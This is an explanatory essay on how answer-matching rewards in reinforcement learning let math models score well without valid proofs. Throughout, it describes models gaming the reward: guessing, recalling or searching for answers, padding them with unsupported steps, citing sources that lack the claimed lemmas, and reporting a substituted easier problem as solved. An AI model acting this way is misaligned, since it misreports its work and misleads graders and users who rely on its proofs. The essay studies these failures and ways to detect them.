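# Answer-matching and shortcut reward in proof training: how a model can score well on proofs without a valid derivation

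## What a reward for proofs pays for

Answer-matching trains language models on mathematics by having a program compare the final answer in each solution a model writes with a stored correct answer. The solution earns a reward of 1 if the two agree and 0 if they do not. This reward is easy to compute, and Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, credit it with raising models from poor results to near-maximum scores in about a year on competitions that grade only the final answer. But the program does not check the derivation, which is the whole task when a problem asks for a proof. A model can earn the reward by recalling the answer, guessing it or searching for it, and then surrounding it with text that looks like mathematics.

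### Answers and proofs

A proof lets a reader check a claim without trusting whoever makes it. Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, calls this property transferability: an expert becomes convinced of the conclusion just by considering each of the steps. His main contrast is with the Miller–Rabin test, a fast test for prime numbers that picks numbers at random below the candidate and runs a quick calculation on each. If the candidate is not prime, at least three quarters of the possible picks will expose it, so the chance that a non-prime survives k picks is at most 1 in 4ᵏ, which is below one in a trillion after twenty picks. Mathematicians still do not accept the printout as a proof. Easwaran explains that its reader has to trust that the picks were random, because an author who wanted to pass off a non-prime could have deliberately chosen numbers that do not expose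 it.

Don Fallis, whose earlier papers Easwaran was answering, replied in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians* that transferability does not explain why mathematicians reject such arguments completely. Their disagreement is about how far transferability explains mathematicians' habits. But a language model has no professional reputation to lose, so it is hard to see what besides transferability could make its text convincing.

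A derivation is the chain of steps meant to establish a result. It is valid if each step follows and nothing needed is missing.

Some problems can be marked by the final answer alone, while others require the marker to read the derivation. The International Mathematical Olympiad's *Problem Shortlist with Solutions* (2011) has both sorts. One combinatorics problem is to find the greatest integer k with a certain property, and a program can mark the result by comparing two integers. An algebra problem requires a proof that, for every n, the numbers from 2 to 3n + 1 can be split into n triples, each giving the sides of an obtuse triangle. The question already contains the conclusion, so every contestant's last line would be the same, and a marker would learn nothing by matching it. A model can also pass true-or-false and fill-in-the-blank questions by guessing, so Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026)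 excluded them from *AdvancedMathBench*, a set of university-level proof problems.

### The training loop

Reinforcement learning changes a model by letting it try things and strengthening whatever scored well. The model in training is the policy. Whatever assigns the reward to its solutions is the grader, which may be a person, another model or a program. A widely used recipe is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. One round goes like this. The policy writes several solutions to the same problem (64 of them in that paper). The grader gives each solution i a reward rᵢ. The method then converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how far the solution stands above or below its own group:

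$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Finally, an update makes solutions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. To keep the policy from changing too abruptly, a clip limits the influence of any one update, and a penalty grows as the policy drifts from a reference copy of itself. Older methods trained a second network to predict a solution's expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a good deal of computation.

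Suppose the policy writes four solutions to one problem, and two graders score them. The first compares each final answer with the reference answer. The second reads the full solution and rewards only a valid derivation of the right answer.

| Solution | Answer reward | Advantage | Derivation reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: valid derivation, right answer | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1.73 |
| B: a guess with padding, right answer | 1 | +1 | 0 | −0.58 |
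| C: careful work, a slip in the last line, wrong answer | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| D: nonsense, wrong answer | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |

Under the answer reward, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so A and B each get +1. Under the derivation reward, the mean for the same four texts is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the guess is now discouraged instead of encouraged.

When the grader gives one reward per solution, every token (a word or piece of a word) in that solution receives the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces the unsupported leap in B exactly as much as the best step in A. Both graders also give C the same reward as D, even though a teacher would want to keep most of C, which is one reason to want rewards finer than 0 and 1.

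Training depends only on reward differences within a group of attempts at the same problem. *QED-Nano* (2026), a project that trained a small model to write proofs, subtracted each problem's mean reward before comparing candidate graders, because a grader that is harsher than another by a constant amount trains the policy in the same way. The policy can learn from a problem only if the grader can tell the attempts apart. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that a group whose members nearly all score the same contributes almost nothing to the update, however many of them are wrong. Under answer-matching, once a policy can guess the answer to a problem every time, all its solutions score 1, every advantage is zero, and the problem no longer pushes the policy towards deriving anything.

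### A solution with full marks and no derivation

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, print a model's attempt at another algebra problem from the 2011 olympiad shortlist. The task is to find all pairs of functions f and g, taking positive integers to positive integers, such that for every n

$$g^{f(n)}(n) + f^{g(n)+1}(n) = 1 + f(n+1) - g(n+1)$$

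The raised numbers mean repetition, not powers: f²(n) is f(f(n)). The only such pair is f(n) = n and g(n) = 1.

The model first guesses f(n) = n with g(n) = n, substitutes n = 1, gets 2 = 1 and rejects the pair. It then tries f(n) = n + 1 with g(n) = n, gets 4 = 2 and rejects that too. Both rejections are valid, since one failure is enough to rule a pair out. Next, under a heading for a different approach, the model gives the correct pair without deriving it. It substitutes n = 1 again, gets 2 = 2, and presents the pair as a solution.

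Passing one case is much weaker evidence than failing one. With f(n) = n, the case n = 1 involves only g(1) and g(2), so any g with g(1) = g(2) = 1 passes, whatever its later values are.

The model still has to show that no other pair works. It assumes that there is another solution, but then substitutes g(n) = 1 and f(n) = n, the pair it has just accepted. It misreads f²(n) as n² and gets n² + 1 = n + 1. Because this does not hold for all n, the model concludes that its pair is the only solution, when the failure would actually mean that its pair is not a solution. Since f²(n) means f(f(n)), which is n here, the correct equation is n + 1 = n + 1. This would have given the model the general check it skipped earlier, but it would not have proved uniqueness, which is the hard part.

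The model's text contains none of the steps in the official International Mathematical Olympiad solution. Because g takes only positive values, the equation forces f(f^{g(n)}(n)) to be smaller than f(n + 1) for every n. If f had its smallest value at some x greater than 1, the inequality at n = x − 1 would give a still smaller value, which is impossible. So f has its minimum only at 1. Repeating the argument upwards, by induction, gives f(n) = n for all n. The equation then reduces to gⁿ(n) + g(n + 1) = 2, and since both terms are positive integers, both equal 1.

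The baseline reward in the experiments of Mang and colleagues is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so the model's text earns full marks. The text is a shortcut solution, which reaches the right answer without a valid derivation. Mang and colleagues call such cases false positives. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, call them solution hacking, and locate the fault at an essential step where a guess or a search has replaced the reasoning that the problem was meant to test. Shortcut solutions can also inflate scores such as the commonly used Pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of N sampled solutions is counted right. If only the answer counts, each extra sample is another chance to get it right by luck.

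### Why shortcut solutions undermine trust

A model's long record of right answers gives a reader some reason to believe its next one, but relying on that record means trusting the model, which a proof was supposed to make unnecessary. The record is also weaker evidence than the prime test provides, because the test's chance of error is at most 1 in 4ᵏ. A model's record comes from problems with stored answers, some of which it may have seen before, and it gives no comparable bound for a problem that nobody has solved.

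A machine-written proof would be most valuable for an unsolved problem, but such a problem has no stored answer to match, so the proof can be judged only by its written argument. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) reports that websites that collect open problems, such as the Erdős problems database, already hold dozens of AI-generated proofs, and that no expert has come forward to check a substantial number of them. In several cases, the people who submitted the proofs have said that they are not qualified to judge them. If a model was trained with a reward that ignored the text above the answer, a fluent argument from that model is poor evidence of a valid proof.

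Tao connects the wider problem to Goodhart's law, as worded by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." He thinks generative AI is unusually prone to this problem because it optimizes for the appearance of a satisfactory output. In reinforcement learning, the usual term for raising the measured reward without doing the task it stands for is reward hacking. The term need not imply intent, since arithmetic alone favors B in the four-solution example above.

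A model that could recognize a bad proof might filter its own work, but Shao and colleagues report that answer-trained models are poor at this too, and often call a proof valid when it contains obvious logical flaws. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with an answer reward on 19,200 problems, and its accuracy on held-back problems rose from 30.0% to 47.5%. They also had it mark each step of 200 written proofs as correct or incorrect. It marked every step correctly in 48.2% of the proofs before training and 48.3% after. On four other tests of proof checking, its score fell by between one and three and a half points, and some of these drops were small enough to be noise. A second copy of the model, which spent the same number of updates learning to check proofs, reached 74.7% on the first test. The results show that a model can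 get better at answering problems without getting better at finding errors in proofs. They come from one small model and one training recipe, however, and don't show whether answer rewards improve a model's own derivations.

Larger models have this weakness to varying degrees. When Kong and colleagues gave current models 888 machine-written proofs that experts had already judged, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 did best on the invalid proofs but still accepted more than a quarter of them. The proofs were harder to judge than average, because the selection favoured plausible ones on which an automatic checker had given conflicting verdicts. These models are also not trained on answer rewards alone, so the figures do not establish the source of the leniency. The results still matter to anyone planning to replace answer-matching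 with a model that reads proofs, because a lenient model would also reward invalid derivations.

### Who can grade a proof

The most direct grader is a mathematician who reads the proof and scores it. Experts who worked with Shao and colleagues did this on a scale of 0, 0.5 and 1, but no team of people can keep up with a training run that produces many solutions to every problem. A general-purpose language model can grade instead, using a rubric, which is a written list of what a solution to the problem must establish. A verifier is a model trained specifically to find errors in proofs and score them. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) uses a verifier to give each complete proof a 0 or a 1, and warns that this reward takes more resources than answer-matching and is more exposed to quirks of the judge. A step checker judges each step of a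 solution separately, and a trained one is also called a process reward model.

The strictest grader is a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that mechanically checks proofs written in a formal language. The theorem must also be written in that language, as a formal statement. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cautions that a successful check shows only that the formal statement follows from its assumptions, which doesn't help if a definition in it differs from the one intended in the original problem.

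## How a model reaches a right answer without deriving it

The functional-equation attempt was easy to fault with an official solution beside it. That comparison often fails, because a valid proof may take a route its marker has never seen. Ren and colleagues instead judge a method by the job it does in the solution. Their definition starts from the ability that a problem tests and the set of methods that experts would accept as exercising it. A solution with the right answer is a hack if, at an essential step, it substitutes a method from outside that set. They apply the definition through three tests:

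1. Does the shortcut replace an essential step? A guess at some incidental value along the way does not count.
2. Does it bypass the ability under test, or exercise it in an unexpected way?
3. Does the reasoning establish the answer, or only show that the answer is compatible with some of the conditions?

The first two tests depend on the purpose of the problem, which graders can disagree about. Graders can apply the third test without knowing the setter's intentions, and it comes closest to checking whether the derivation is valid.

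### Routes to the answer

A model may remember the answer. One physics problem asks for the shape of a hanging elastic rope whose natural length is zero, which the solver should derive from the law of elasticity. The model that Ren and colleagues describe got stuck on the tension in the rope, wrote "let's recall known fact", and gave the correct answer, a parabola. It then added two lines of justification that it had not used to reach the answer.

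Guessing and checking needs no memory of the problem. Mang and colleagues asked several models how many pairs of positive real numbers (a, b) satisfy

$$(1+2a)(2+2b)(2a+b) = 32ab$$

Claude 4 Sonnet found a pair by trial, reported that some other values failed, and concluded that there was only one solution. The count is right, but the check proves only that a solution exists, and infinitely many pairs remain untried. Uniqueness follows from the fact that the sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product. The three factors are therefore at least 2√(2a), 4√b and 2√(2ab). These bounds multiply to exactly 32ab, so each factor must equal its bound, which forces a = 1/2 and b = 1.

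A model can also reach a right answer by generalizing from a few cases, a fallacy that *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025), a study of olympiad solutions, calls proof by example. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) gives an example from the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, which asks for every positive integer n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a solution for n = 1. For n = 2 it tried one combination, which failed, and then claimed that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upwards. This conclusion is true and has a short proof, which the model did not give. If n is at least 3, the equation forces b, then a, then c to be even, so halving all three gives a smaller solution. Positive integers cannot keep shrinking forever, so no solution exists. For n = 2, the same argument works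 with divisibility by 3.

Matching more cases does not necessarily single out the right formula. One model in the collection of Ren and colleagues was asked for a closed form of a sequence that begins 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9 and has 16 in tenth place. It proposed the multiples of the golden ratio, about 1.618, rounded down to whole numbers. But any multiplier from 1.6 up to 5/3 gives the same seven terms.

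A model can also assume a formula without proving it, which looks respectable because it resembles citing a theorem. In one problem, the model had to find the greatest length of a closed tour through 1038 equally spaced points on a circle. It asserted that the maximum for 2m points "is known to be" 2m² − 2m + 2, checked the formula for 4, 6 and 8 points, and substituted m = 519. It gave no argument that a longer tour is impossible. The three checks are also weaker than they look, because some quadratic fits any three values.

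Numerical search is the hardest case to classify. The problem gives a 32-digit number N and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is N. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162.3, tested the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 for primality, and multiplied candidate runs of primes until one product matched. Ren and colleagues call this a hack on all three tests. They argue that the search replaces the number theory the problem is about, and that the final check shows only that the candidate matches the given product.

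Their verdict on the third test is doubtful. The six primes only have to match the product, and a whole number has only one factorization into primes, so no other six could work. If the model really did the calculations, its derivation is valid. A trainer who wants valid proofs has no reason to penalize it, though one who wants the model to practice a particular technique does. Someone still needs to check that the model did the calculations. In another solution, a model claimed to have exhaustively checked the primality of a number that equals 23² × 1867. An automatic judge accepted the claim, and an expert refuted it by doing the arithmetic.

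A model can also solve an easier problem that has the same answer. For example, when asked for the largest possible area of a triangle, it may assume that the triangle is equilateral. The answer is right if the largest triangle is equilateral. Models sometimes make the substitution openly. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it*, gave three recent models engineering problems that were physically impossible. The models failed to reject the problem in 12 of 90 replies. In 11 of those 12, they stated the flaw, answered a corrected problem and still reported the original as solved. A grader could have caught these cases by comparing the problem the model solved with the one it was given.

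Ren and colleagues sort shortcuts into five strategies and a remainder that includes problem substitution. Of 405 hacked mathematics solutions, 44.0% relied on guessing a formula, 24.7% on guessing an answer (often from memory), 9.1% on numerical search, 8.4% on guessing a pattern and 7.2% on enumeration, and 6.7% fell into the remainder. Formula guessing made up about two thirds of hacked solutions in physics, and answer guessing made up 60% in chemistry. These shares are rough, because an expert and an early version of the automatic judge agreed on the kind of shortcut in only 47.8% of the 67 solutions that both had flagged.

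### When the same technique is legitimate

Trial, citation, enumeration and computation all appear in good proofs, so a grader that penalized them by name would reject valid work. Ren and colleagues draw the line by the role each technique plays:

| Shortcut | Legitimate use |
|---|---|
| A guessed answer passes conditions that other candidates might also pass | Trying candidates is the accepted method, and the check is conclusive |
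| The solution asserts as "known" a formula that it should derive | The solution cites an established theorem that the task allows, and applies it correctly |
| A few cases stand in for a general argument | The cases cover every possibility, or a proof covers the general claim |
| Numerical search replaces an analytical derivation | Computation checks a result already derived |
| The solution drops a condition and solves the simpler problem | The solution states and justifies an approximation that the task permits |

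Two chemistry solutions show how similar the columns can be. Both try candidates for an unknown metal salt. In the legitimate one, the model first uses the data to write an equation relating the metal's mass to the mass of the rest, then tries iron, checks every condition and uses the equation to rule out the other candidates. In the other, the model retrieves thallium sulfate from memory, confirms that it is 81% metal by mass, and stops. Thallium carbonate is 87% metal and thallium nitrate is 77%, so the data could have ruled both out, but the model never computed either figure.

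Checking individual steps for mistakes is a poor way to find shortcuts. A correctly executed bisection, which closes in on a root by repeatedly halving an interval, contains no false step even if the problem required an exact derivation. Ren and colleagues ran a step checker on 226 solutions with right answers, and it flagged errors in 85.3% of the hacked solutions but also in 53.0% of the clean ones. Honest solutions often contain local slips, and a trainer has to decide how much those matter.

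### Shortcuts and slips

Mang and colleagues built their own classification of errors from the solutions of a Qwen3-4B model they had trained with an answer reward. Four annotators read the model's four solutions to each of 170 competition and school problems, looking for right answers with unsound reasoning. They found six types of error. One solution can contain several, as the functional-equation attempt did. The last column of the table uses the tests of Ren and colleagues to draw a distinction that Mang and colleagues do not make.

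| Error type | Typical case | Count | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x is not 0 | 34 | Usually a slip |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 | Lucky error |
| Inductive overgeneralization | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then concludes for all n | 21 | Shortcut |
| Miracle steps | Jumps from confused working to the right value | 21 | Shortcut |
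| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral | 18 | Shortcut |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finds −5 instead of 5 when only the absolute value matters | 15 | Slip |

On this reading, 60 of the 131 errors are shortcuts, 49 are slips, and the other 22 are wrong methods that happened to give the right number. "Shortcut" describes these 22 poorly because they aren't deliberate attempts to bypass the reasoning, but a solution that depends on one still has no valid derivation.

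Two models reached the right answer to one geometry problem, and both made an error, but only the second gave a valid derivation. In the problem, a process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the question is where it started. The first model treated each of the three moves as a whole round, so it undid two rounds instead of six. Its answer was right only because two rounds always return a point to its starting place, which its solution did not mention. The second model proved that fact and used it to get the answer, then made an arithmetic mistake in an unnecessary check. A reward based only on the answer gives both solutions full marks, and a grader that fails any solution containing an error gives both zero.

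Neglected preconditions, the most common type, are harder to judge. Dividing by x is harmless if x = 0 is plainly impossible, but otherwise the proof may have lost a case. The instructions to human judges in *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of graded machine-written proofs, base the deduction on how easily an error can be repaired. A proof loses about one point out of seven for a missed edge case that is easy to settle or a calculation mistake that is easy to fix, and it counts as correct if it scores five or more.

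### Where the right answer comes from

In a solution with a miracle step, the working before the jump could not have produced the answer. To find out whether the model could reach it some other way, Mang and colleagues made the model give a final answer with no reasoning. They used beam search, which keeps the most probable partial answers as the text grows, and collected the top 64 candidates. Across four problem sets, the right answer was among the 64 for between 33% and 73% of problems. The figure was 83% for problems where the model's solution had contained a miracle step, compared with 63% for problems where its solution was unsound in other ways.

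Mang and colleagues think memorization from earlier training probably contributed. They doubt that the problems were easy, because the model solved fewer than 20% of such competition problems on a single try, even with reasoning. Blind guessing would not explain the right answers either. One of the four sets comes from AIME, an American contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one 6.4% of the time.

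Informed guessing is harder to rule out. The printed candidates for one AIME problem, whose answer is 468, include 312, 208, 325 and 338, and twelve of the thirteen shown are multiples of 13. For another problem, whose answer is 809, the candidates include 506, 1012 and 1518, which are a quarter, a half and three quarters of 2024, the year of the contest. These lists look as if the model combined numbers from the question in plausible ways, which is closer to using a heuristic than to remembering an answer. Mang and colleagues object that heuristics should work less well on OlympiadBench, where answers can be formulas or functions, but recall there was comparable. However, the sample answers they print from that set include 2, 2n − 2 and f(x) = 1/x, which are all natural first guesses.

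The gap between 83% and 63% could reflect either memorized answers or answers that are easy to guess, since both would appear in the probe and let the model jump to them. Mang and colleagues call the link to memorization correlational. There is also evidence that models take shortcuts on problems that were not leaked. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* repeated its search for illogical jumps on the 2024 Putnam exam, which took place after the models' training data ended. Manual review confirmed 14 of 17 suspected cases.

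A model that produces the right answer among 64 candidates may not be able to identify which one is right. In training, the answer reward makes that selection by reinforcing any attempt that reaches the right value.

It is less clear whether answer rewards create the habit. Ren and colleagues conjecture that these rewards encourage it, since guessing and checking earns more reward than giving up, but they don't claim causal proof. The Putnam study found illogical shortcuts in models with and without reinforcement learning on checkable answers. In all three pairs it compared, the model with that training took fewer shortcuts. The paired models may differ in other ways, so answer rewards could still contribute to shortcuts, but the result is evidence against the idea that shortcuts come only from these rewards.

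### When the problem already states the conclusion

A problem that begins "prove that" leaves no answer to recall or guess, but a model can still recall how such proofs usually go, which is not necessarily a fault. In the First Proof tests, mathematicians set problems from their own unpublished research and experts referee the results. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *First Proof Second Batch* that three of four AI systems solved a geometry problem by adapting the published proof of a similar theorem. The referees complained about missing credit but accepted the mathematics subject to minor revisions.

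Borrowing the structure of an old solution can cause errors where the new problem differs from the old one. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) tested models on altered versions of 279 hard problems and traced many of the errors to memorized techniques that the models applied without checking that they still fitted. In a research proof, the point of difference is often the step that made the problem worth setting. The First Proof referees repeatedly saw proofs that worked out the routine parts in meticulous detail but covered the hardest steps with a phrase such as "standard arguments", or with a citation to a paper that did not contain the claim.

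Two submissions on a probability problem competently reduced the question to two lemmas and attributed both to the literature, but the cited sources contained neither. The reviewers constructed an explicit counterexample to the main lemma in one submission. In the other, even a slightly weaker version of the corresponding lemma would have implied a form of an open conjecture. A submission on another problem quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove, citing a paper that contained no such theorem. The deduction from that theorem was trivial and correct, so a grader who checked only whether each step followed from the last would have found no error.

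A model can skip a derivation without inventing a source. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, examined eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-range model, on questions from the first First Proof batch. They confirmed no fabricated citations, but every proof rested on at least one important unsupported claim. One question was whether shifting a certain random field by a smooth function leaves the same events with probability zero. The model wrote that the field's distribution was equivalent, in that sense, to a simpler one, called this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory", and reasoned correctly from there to the wrong answer. The claimed equivalence is false in three dimensions, and the correct answer depends on that fact. Comparing the model's answer with a stored one would have exposed this mistake.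 If the task had been to prove a true statement, the same kind of assertion would have led to the required last line.

In proof tasks, too, a model may solve an easier problem than the one it was given. A question in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) asks for a Markov chain, a process that moves at random between states, with a given long-run distribution. A standard method uses the target distribution to set the probability of each move, so the setter forbade describing the moves in terms of the polynomials that define the target. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee report that a model used the standard method anyway. In some other runs, it replaced the polynomials with simpler related ones. On a geometry question, the model smoothed a surface correctly near each corner but never checked that the local pieces fitted together.

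Some systems do produce correct proofs. In the third First Proof batch, released in October 2026, referees judged OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correct on seven of ten problems and a system called ProofCouncil correct on nine, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Graders still have to distinguish correct proofs from ones that only look correct. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), which tests models on research conjectures, the reviewer must reject a proof that contains a false or unjustified substantive step, uses circular reasoning, omits a necessary case, relies on an unmet hypothesis, or proves a weaker or different statement. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, if a model calls a step trivial and the reason is not immediately obvious, the judge should assume that the model does not know how to derive it.

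Searching for suspicious wording finds only some of the gaps in a proof. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee searched their eight proofs for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument", then had a second model judge whether each flagged claim needed support. The second model confirmed five claims, all of them genuine gaps, but they came from only four of the proofs. Each of the other four proofs used a real theorem or a familiar manipulation outside the conditions under which it holds, without any such phrase. To find those gaps, a grader has to check whether each theorem's conditions hold where the proof uses it.

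## When the final answer alone can serve as the reward

Finding gaps like these takes far more work than comparing two numbers, so a trainer has good reason to ask whether the comparison is enough. An answer reward reinforces both shortcuts and valid derivations when they reach the right answer. If valid derivations do so more often, the reward may favor them without anyone checking the steps.

### The case for answer rewards

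An answer reward needs only a stored answer and a short program. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic graders, reports that when rule-based programs accept a mathematical answer, the answer is correct at least 99% of the time. Their usual mistake is to reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form, such as 0.5 for 1/2. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, one such program rejected 10.4% of the correct answers and accepted no incorrect ones. A language model used as the grader accepted 33.6% of the incorrect answers.

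Style also has no effect on a program that only compares numbers. Language models acting as judges, by contrast, have approved replies that consisted of a single colon. In one training run in the survey, the judge rewarded the opening words of an argument, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". According to the blog post *The Inferences We Make Along the Way*, DeepSeek avoided trained reward models when it built its reasoning model R1 because it feared this kind of reward hacking.

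Answer rewards produced the near-maximum contest scores that Shao and colleagues describe, and they can still work when many of them are wrong. When experimenters reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards.

Rewarding only the final answer can even teach a model to work in steps that nobody showed it. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) proved this for a very simple transformer, the type of network behind language models, in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*. The task lists the links of two separate chains in any order, names a starting point on one chain and asks for the end of that chain. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no network of fixed depth can reliably give the end in a single step, so the model has to write intermediate points,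 but the reward depends only on the last point it writes. A model that moved back and forth along the chain could also earn almost full reward, but training converges on the direct route, link by link. The proof requires enough training examples that start near the end of a chain. Without them, the model hardly changes even after exponentially long training.

In that puzzle, guessing cannot do as well as working out the answer, but ordinary competition problems don't guarantee this. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) calls answer-checked tasks "intrinsically difficult to reward-hack", which is fair if the goal is a correct answer. If the goal is a valid derivation, every shortcut solution is a successful hack, and the 99% figure does not protect against it.

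### When right answers favor valid derivations

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition under which rewarding only the final answer still favors valid derivations. For a single problem, let p be the share of the policy's attempts that contain a valid derivation, α the chance of a right answer when the derivation is valid, and β the chance when it is invalid. The paper's theorem states that if α is greater than β, a GRPO update increases p on average, assuming a large group of attempts whose rewards are not all equal.

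The proof takes only a few lines. The average reward in the group is

$$\mu = p\alpha + (1-p)\beta$$

Since each reward is 0 or 1, the standard deviation is σ = √(μ(1 − μ)). The average advantages under GRPO are therefore

$$A_{\text{valid}} = \frac{\alpha-\mu}{\sigma} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{invalid}} = \frac{\beta-\mu}{\sigma} = -\frac{p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

Both signs depend only on whether α exceeds β. The table shows three cases in which one attempt in five has a valid derivation (p = 0.2).

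| Case | α | β | μ | σ | Valid: average advantage | Invalid: average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts usually fail | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.49 | +0.97 | −0.24 |
| The model has memorized the answer | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.24 | −0.17 | +0.04 |
| The problem states the conclusion | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | none | none |

In the second case, the model derives the answer correctly one time in five but occasionally miscopies the result. The rest of the time, it writes a poor argument and gives the answer from memory. Training now discourages the valid derivations because answering from memory produces the correct final answer slightly more often.

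The third case is the proof task, where matching the stated conclusion gives the policy no signal. A model trained on answers can then improve at proofs only if skills carry over from other problems. *The Inferences We Make Along the Way* reports that they carried over only partially in the models of 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini solved the two easier problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. On a problem of medium difficulty, none of the dozens of samples from Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini included the routine first step of replacing a polynomial with many real roots by a factor with just enough of them. Current systems prove much harder statements, but some developers now reward proofs directly, so those successes are weak evidence of what carries over from training on answers.

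Gupta and Joshi describe a more general form of the same condition. For a grader that makes random mistakes, the strength of the training signal is proportional to the share of good solutions it accepts minus the share of bad ones it accepts. If "good" means validly derived, this difference is α − β for an answer check that accepts a share α of the good solutions and β of the bad. The policy drifts when the difference is zero and gets worse when it is negative.

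### How far the reward can raise the share of valid derivations

The theorem compares the average advantage of valid and invalid attempts. An individual shortcut solution with the right answer receives the same advantage as a valid derivation, +1.18 in the first row of the table. Invalid attempts have a lower average only because more of them end in wrong answers.

This limits what the reward can do on one problem. Suppose the policy makes 1,000 attempts under the first row's conditions. Of the 200 valid attempts, 180 reach the right answer, as do 240 of the 800 invalid ones. Now suppose that training raises the probability of every attempt that reaches the right answer by the same factor, and wrong answers gradually disappear. The ratio of valid derivations to shortcut solutions among the right answers stays at 180 to 240, so the overall share of valid derivations rises from 20% and levels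 off at 180/420, about 43%. Meanwhile β rises from 0.3 towards 1, because the remaining invalid attempts increasingly reach the right answer.

The same arithmetic gives a smaller effect for the memorized answer than its reversed signs suggest. With 180 valid derivations and 760 shortcut solutions, the valid share falls only from 20% to 19%. The main harm is that training on this problem no longer teaches the model to derive anything.

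Wen and colleagues expect β to fall during training as the model stops using spurious methods to reach the answer. The reward on a single problem does not produce that effect, but training on many problems might. One set of parameters produces all the solutions, so a valid method can help with hundreds of problems, whereas a memorized answer helps with only one. The theorem does not cover this transfer, and Wen and colleagues concede that α may sometimes fail to exceed β, in which case training could reinforce faulty reasoning. The share of right answers that have valid derivations is therefore the figure to watch. If it rises during training, the model is learning something it could not learn from the reward on each problem separately.

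### Counting only valid derivations

Wen and colleagues were responding to a dispute, which *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out, over whether reinforcement learning improves a model's reasoning or only helps it select solutions it could already produce. The sceptics' main evidence was that an untrained base model, given enough attempts, often catches up with its trained version on Pass@N. Wen and colleagues reply that many of the base model's successes are lucky. They propose CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and K is the number of attempts. A problem counts as solved only if at least one attempt has both a right answer and a valid derivation. From G sampled attempts, of which D meet both requirements, they estimate it as

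$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \binom{G-D}{K}\Big/\binom{G}{K}$$

The fraction is the chance that K attempts, drawn without replacement from the G, include none of the D good ones. Suppose four of a model's ten attempts have right answers, but only one of those four has a valid derivation. Ordinary Pass@5 is then 98%, and CoT-Pass@5 is 50%.

The experiment compared Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model trained on answer rewards, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The base model caught up on Pass@K and sometimes overtook the trained model, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every K on the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because that contest took place after the base model's training data ended. Results were weaker on other benchmarks. The base model already solved most problems within a few attempts on MATH-500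 and AMC23, another competition set. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems and free-form answers.

The stricter measure removes lucky answers like one the base model gave to an AIME problem. In the problem, each corner of an octagon is colored red or blue at random, and the task is to find the probability that some rotation moves every blue corner to a position that was red. The model counted 1, 8, 20, 40 and 46 suitable colorings with zero, one, two, three and four blue corners. The correct counts are 1, 8, 28, 56 and 22. Both lists add up to 115, so the model's final answer was right although three of its five counts were wrong.

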